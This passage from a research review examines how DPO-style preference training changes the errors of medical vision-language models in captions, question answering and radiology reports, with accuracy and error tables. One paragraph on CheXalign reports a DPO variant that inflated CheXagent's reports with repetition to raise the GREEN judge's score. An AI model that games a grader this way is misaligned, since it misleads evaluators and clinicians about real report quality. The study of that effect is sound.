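| MMedPO | 15.0 | 17.5 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 35.0 | 60.0 |

With Text-Hallu, severe misreadings in captions fell from 82.5% to 50%, and minor ones rose from 7.5% to 30%. (The study's introduction gives the first figure as 90%, which is the total of severe and minor errors.) Thirteen fewer captions had a severe error, nine more had a minor one, and four more had none. Supervised fine-tuning did not produce this improvement, so the rejected answers did help here.

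Kim and colleagues conclude that DPO shifts errors from severe to minor without resolving them. Errors can become less severe because the text is vaguer. After Text-Hallu, 22 of the 40 reports named a location too broadly, for example "right lung" instead of "right lower lobe", up from nine. But supervised fine-tuning raised that number to 24 and hardly reduced severe errors, so vagueness cannot be the whole explanation. In captions, Text-Hallu lowered the number that named the wrong kind of image, such as calling a pathology slide a photograph, from 11 to five, while the number that named the wrong body part rose from six to 11.

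### Pairs about modality, side and anatomy

The same team built 10,000 pairs around the mistakes the raters had found. Software searched the training answers for words from four lists, covering modality (image type), side or position, anatomy, and specific location. GPT-4o replaced the matching word with a plausible wrong one, such as "left" for "right", and kept the rest of the answer. For pairs of images, the team retrieved a similar image that differed in the same attribute. The table shows LLaVA-Med's accuracy in per cent.

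| Questions | Number | Before | Supervised | Best earlier DPO | Targeted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,231 | 38.7 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Modality | 557 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 63.6 | 69.4 |
| Side or position | 522 | 26.6 | 30.2 | 32.9 | 35.9 |
| Anatomy | 6,233 | 40.3 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| Specific location | 813 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 14.9 | 20.8 |

This result is a clear counterexample to the idea that DPO adds nothing on medical questions, but the team did not test supervised fine-tuning on the examples behind the targeted pairs. The supervised model learned only from the original 10,000 examples. The new examples all contain words from the lists the team used to sort the test questions, so supervised fine-tuning on them might have produced part of the gain.

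The model could have become better at recognizing these features or better at using cues it already had. It could also have learned which of the listed words are usually right, without using the image. This third explanation is unlikely because the image-only version of the training reached 45.6%, the same as the text-only version, and its loss, which works like mDPO's image term, cannot reward a mere preference for certain words. The model must therefore have learned to respond differently to different images, although the retrieved images may also differ in ways unrelated to the intended attribute.

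Preference training more plausibly corrects errors about modality by improving how the model uses cues it already has. A CT scan differs from a photograph across the whole image, so the encoder is unlikely to lose the difference, and the model probably lacked a reliable link from it to the right word. Errors about left and right can come from a difference in convention. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) shows an abdominal CT on which HuatuoGPT-Vision named a side of the patient's body, while the question and the answer key referred to the sides of the picture. Training can correct that answer without changing what the model perceives.

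Better recognition is a more plausible explanation for the gains on anatomy and specific location. Probing for each attribute before and after training would show whether recognition improved. After training, the model still answered about two thirds of the questions about side or position incorrectly.

### Rewarding only the decisive words

Targeted pairs may work better partly because their answers differ in little besides the target. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues examined which words gain reward in ordinary medical pairs. They scored the same chest X-ray reports with three trained models and recorded which model had raised the probability of the medical words most, relative to the reference model. Plain DPO ranked first on 14% of reports, MMedPO on 27% and the team's own method, FIRE-MPO, on 59%. For the remaining words, plain DPO ranked first most often, on 36% of reports, where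 chance would be 33%. These figures only compare the models with each other, so they do not show how much of DPO's total reward went to medical words.

The usual way of making medical pairs encourages this. Developers take the radiologist's text as the better answer and the model's own as the worse one, and the two differ in length and layout as well as in content. In the team's experiment, DPO on such pairs made the model's answers as short as the references and improved its ranking of the training pairs, but did not improve its medical accuracy. In one of the team's examples, HuatuoGPT-Vision after DPO correctly answered a bare "No" when asked whether a chest X-ray showed consolidation. In another, it wrongly answered "No" when asked whether the sharp angles between the diaphragm and ribs were preserved, a question it had answered correctly before DPO. A bias towards a short "No" would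 explain both answers, but two examples are too few to establish one.

FIRE-MPO edits only the wrong medical phrases in the model's own answer, and the loss counts only the edited phrases. If $m(v)$ is the DPO margin on those phrases with the original image, and $v'$ is a copy with noise over the relevant region, the main loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(m(v)\big) - \gamma\log\sigma\big(-m(v')\big)$$

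The second term reverses the preference when noise hides the evidence. Another term keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of the reference model.

Reversing the preference should discourage answers that do not depend on the image, but only weakly, because $\gamma$ is only 0.1. A shift that does not depend on the image gives both images the same margin, and the loss keeps falling, from 0.76 to 0.34, until that margin reaches $\ln(1/\gamma)$, or about 2.3. The reversal also makes little sense for some questions. If an X-ray shows no collapsed lung, for example, the noise covers the lungs and training then favours the answer that there is one.

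The image term contributed little. Removing it lowered average performance over three sets of tests from 69.7 to 69.3, while removing the term that keeps the model close to the reference model lowered it to 61.5. Building pairs from edited versions of the model's own answers helped even with plain DPO, which scored 64.3 with them on SLAKE, a set of questions about scans, and 62.0 with pairs in the style of the reference answers. The full FIRE-MPO loss raised the score from 64.3 to 68.1.

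The team froze the encoder and projector, so every gain came from how the language model processed the same image tokens. Plain DPO left attention to the relevant region close to its level before preference training, while FIRE-MPO preserved more of that attention in the deeper layers. This is consistent with better use of evidence the model already had. But the training and test questions came from the same collections, and the study has no supervised baseline, so some of the improvement may come from learning conventions like the one about left and right.

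### False findings and missed findings

A false finding can send a healthy patient for further tests, and a missed one can delay treatment. Two studies report enough to distinguish these two errors. The FIRE-MPO study tested reports on the IU-Xray collection. Liu, Wei and colleagues trained report-writing models for X-rays and CT in *RRG-DPO*.

RRG-DPO takes its rejected answers from real reports. For each correct report, software retrieves the 20 most similar reports from other patients and picks the one whose list of abnormalities differs most. Sentences in the rejected report that do not conflict with the correct report may describe the image well, so an extra term in the loss stops their probability from falling. RRG-DPO trains only the part of each model that writes the text.

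The table is calculated from the precision and recall in the two studies. EKAGen writes X-ray reports and CT2Rep writes CT reports.

| Model | Training | Reported findings that are false (%) | Real findings missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | None | 23.6 | 41.5 |
| | Plain DPO | 25.9 | 40.7 |
| | MMedPO | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| | FIRE-MPO | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 14.9 | 28.8 |
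| | Plain DPO | 17.3 | 28.8 |
| | FIRE-MPO | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| EKAGen | None | 54.4 | 63.3 |
| | Plain DPO, similar reports | 55.9 | 54.1 |
| | RRG-DPO | 53.8 | 51.3 |
| CT2Rep | None | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| | RRG-DPO | 72.5 | 76.8 |

Plain DPO did not reduce the share of false findings in any of the three models tested with it. After MMedPO training, HuatuoGPT-Vision reported more real findings and more false ones, much as it would if its criterion for reporting a finding had dropped. FIRE-MPO reduced both missed findings and false findings in both models, which a change of criterion alone cannot do.

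RRG-DPO mainly reduced misses. With EKAGen, the share of real findings missed fell by 12 percentage points, while the share of reported findings that were false hardly changed. A model that reports more findings at the same precision also reports more false ones, so the improvement is not purely a gain in sensitivity. The evaluation checks each report for 14 labels. If a fifth of them are present, a rough calculation shows EKAGen's false alarm rate rising from about 11% to 14% and its sensitivity $d'$ from 0.89 to 1.04. Lowering the criterion enough to produce the new false alarm rate would by itself have cut misses by about six points, or half of the improvement.

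The choice of rejected reports may explain why the models began to report more abnormalities. For a patient with several abnormalities, a report that lists none differs as much as possible from the correct one, so many pairs probably teach the model that mentioning abnormalities is better. When the rejected reports were chosen at random, plain DPO made EKAGen worse on every measure, presumably because random reports are too easy to tell from the correct one.

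*CheXalign* (Hein, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained to write better reports also does better on other tasks, though it did not separate the two kinds of error. CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, wrote four reports per image. Automatic measures compared these with the radiologist's report, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. The best of five training methods raised an average score for correctly reported findings from 47.9 to 54.6. On six other tasks, including identifying diseases and answering questions, average accuracy rose only from 76.0% to 76.2%. For identifying a single disease, it rose from 62.8% to 63.2%.

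If training had made CheXagent much better at recognizing disease, its answers to direct questions should also have improved somewhat. The result is consistent with training having changed which findings the model writes down. The evidence is indirect, because the other tasks used different images and answer formats, and a flat average can hide small changes on individual tasks. For example, in the newer CheXagent-2, DPO raised single-disease accuracy from 65.5% to 66.7% but lowered accuracy on general questions from 83.2% to 80.5%.

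The same study includes a clear example of training that improved a model's score rather than its reports. With GREEN, an automatic measure of report quality, as the judge, one version of DPO raised the average length of CheXagent's reports from 56 to 140 words, and the added text was mostly repetition.

Preference training can improve a model's answers to direct questions when the preference pairs concern those questions. In *CheXPO*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 30,000 pairs taken from about 5% of its supervised training data. They chose questions that the model answered wrongly, or correctly but with low confidence. When the model's answer was correct, they made the rejected answer by changing the abnormality, location or severity. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.7% overall, from 71.5% to 80.7% on questions about abnormalities, from 43.9% to 49.4% on location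 and from 62.2% to 69.1% on severity.

These gains are larger than most in this field, but they are measured against the model before the extra training. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that another supervised pass over the same difficult examples might have produced some of the improvement. Accuracy also combines false findings with missed ones, so it does not show which type of error was reduced. The supervised model was more confident than average when it was wrong about an abnormality. Such errors are harder to find by looking for uncertain answers, and simply making the model more cautious would not reliably remove them.

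### Errors read from written reasoning

Most of these studies evaluate a model by its final text. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* also used the reasoning that models wrote before answering. In August 2025, it tested five general-purpose models, radiologists and trainees on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. These models are now several generations old, but the classification of their errors is still useful. The table compares that classification with the 1978 categories of search, recognition and decision error.

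| Error type in RadLE | Example from GPT-5 | Closest 1978 category |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | Does not mention a bulge at the lower end of a ureter | Any of the three |
| Over-detection | Reports cysts in normal kidneys | None |
| Mislocalization | Finds a cyst in the chest but does not place it in the heart | None |
| Misinterpretation | Notes a raised collarbone but diagnoses a dislocated shoulder | Decision error, or missing knowledge |
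| Premature closure | Settles on one brain disease because the pons is affected | Decision error, or missing knowledge |
| Findings and summary disagree | Describes signs of overinflated lungs but calls the X-ray normal | Decision error |

The 1978 study covered only missed nodules, so it did not classify false findings or wrong locations. The RadLE classification is broader, but its under-detection category combines the types of misses that the 1978 study distinguished. It also lists biases that may contribute to an error, of which neglect of a relevant region is the closest to a search error. In one scan, GPT-5's answer focused on an artefact in the spleen and did not mention the shrunken liver or the swollen veins in the oesophagus.

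A model's written reasoning cannot show at which stage it missed a finding. If GPT-5 does not mention the liver, any of the three types of error described in 1978 could be the cause. RadLE describes its bias patterns as tendencies rather than established mechanisms.

Even when a finding appears in the reasoning, the source of the error can be unclear. GPT-5 reported cysts in both kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. It may have misread the kidneys and drawn a reasonable conclusion, or it may have leaned towards the diagnosis first and then described the cysts that usually go with it. The order of the sentences does not show which happened, because the model can favour a diagnosis before it writes about the kidneys.

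The contradiction about the lungs is the most likely example of a decision error, since the signs were already in the model's context as text. Even there, the model may not have known what the signs meant together. In another case, GPT-5 identified two abnormal joints between bones of the foot but reported only one, probably because the instructions asked for a single diagnosis. Changing the instructions would be simpler than preference training.

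Preference training makes the problem worse, because it changes the text that the classification relies on. If preference pairs taught a model to describe fewer findings and keep its conclusion consistent with them, raters would see fewer false findings and contradictions even if the model identified only as much in each image as before. The expert ratings of LLaVA-Med have the same weakness. Its captions contained fewer severe errors after DPO, but the ratings cannot show whether the model recognized more or described what it had recognized more carefully.
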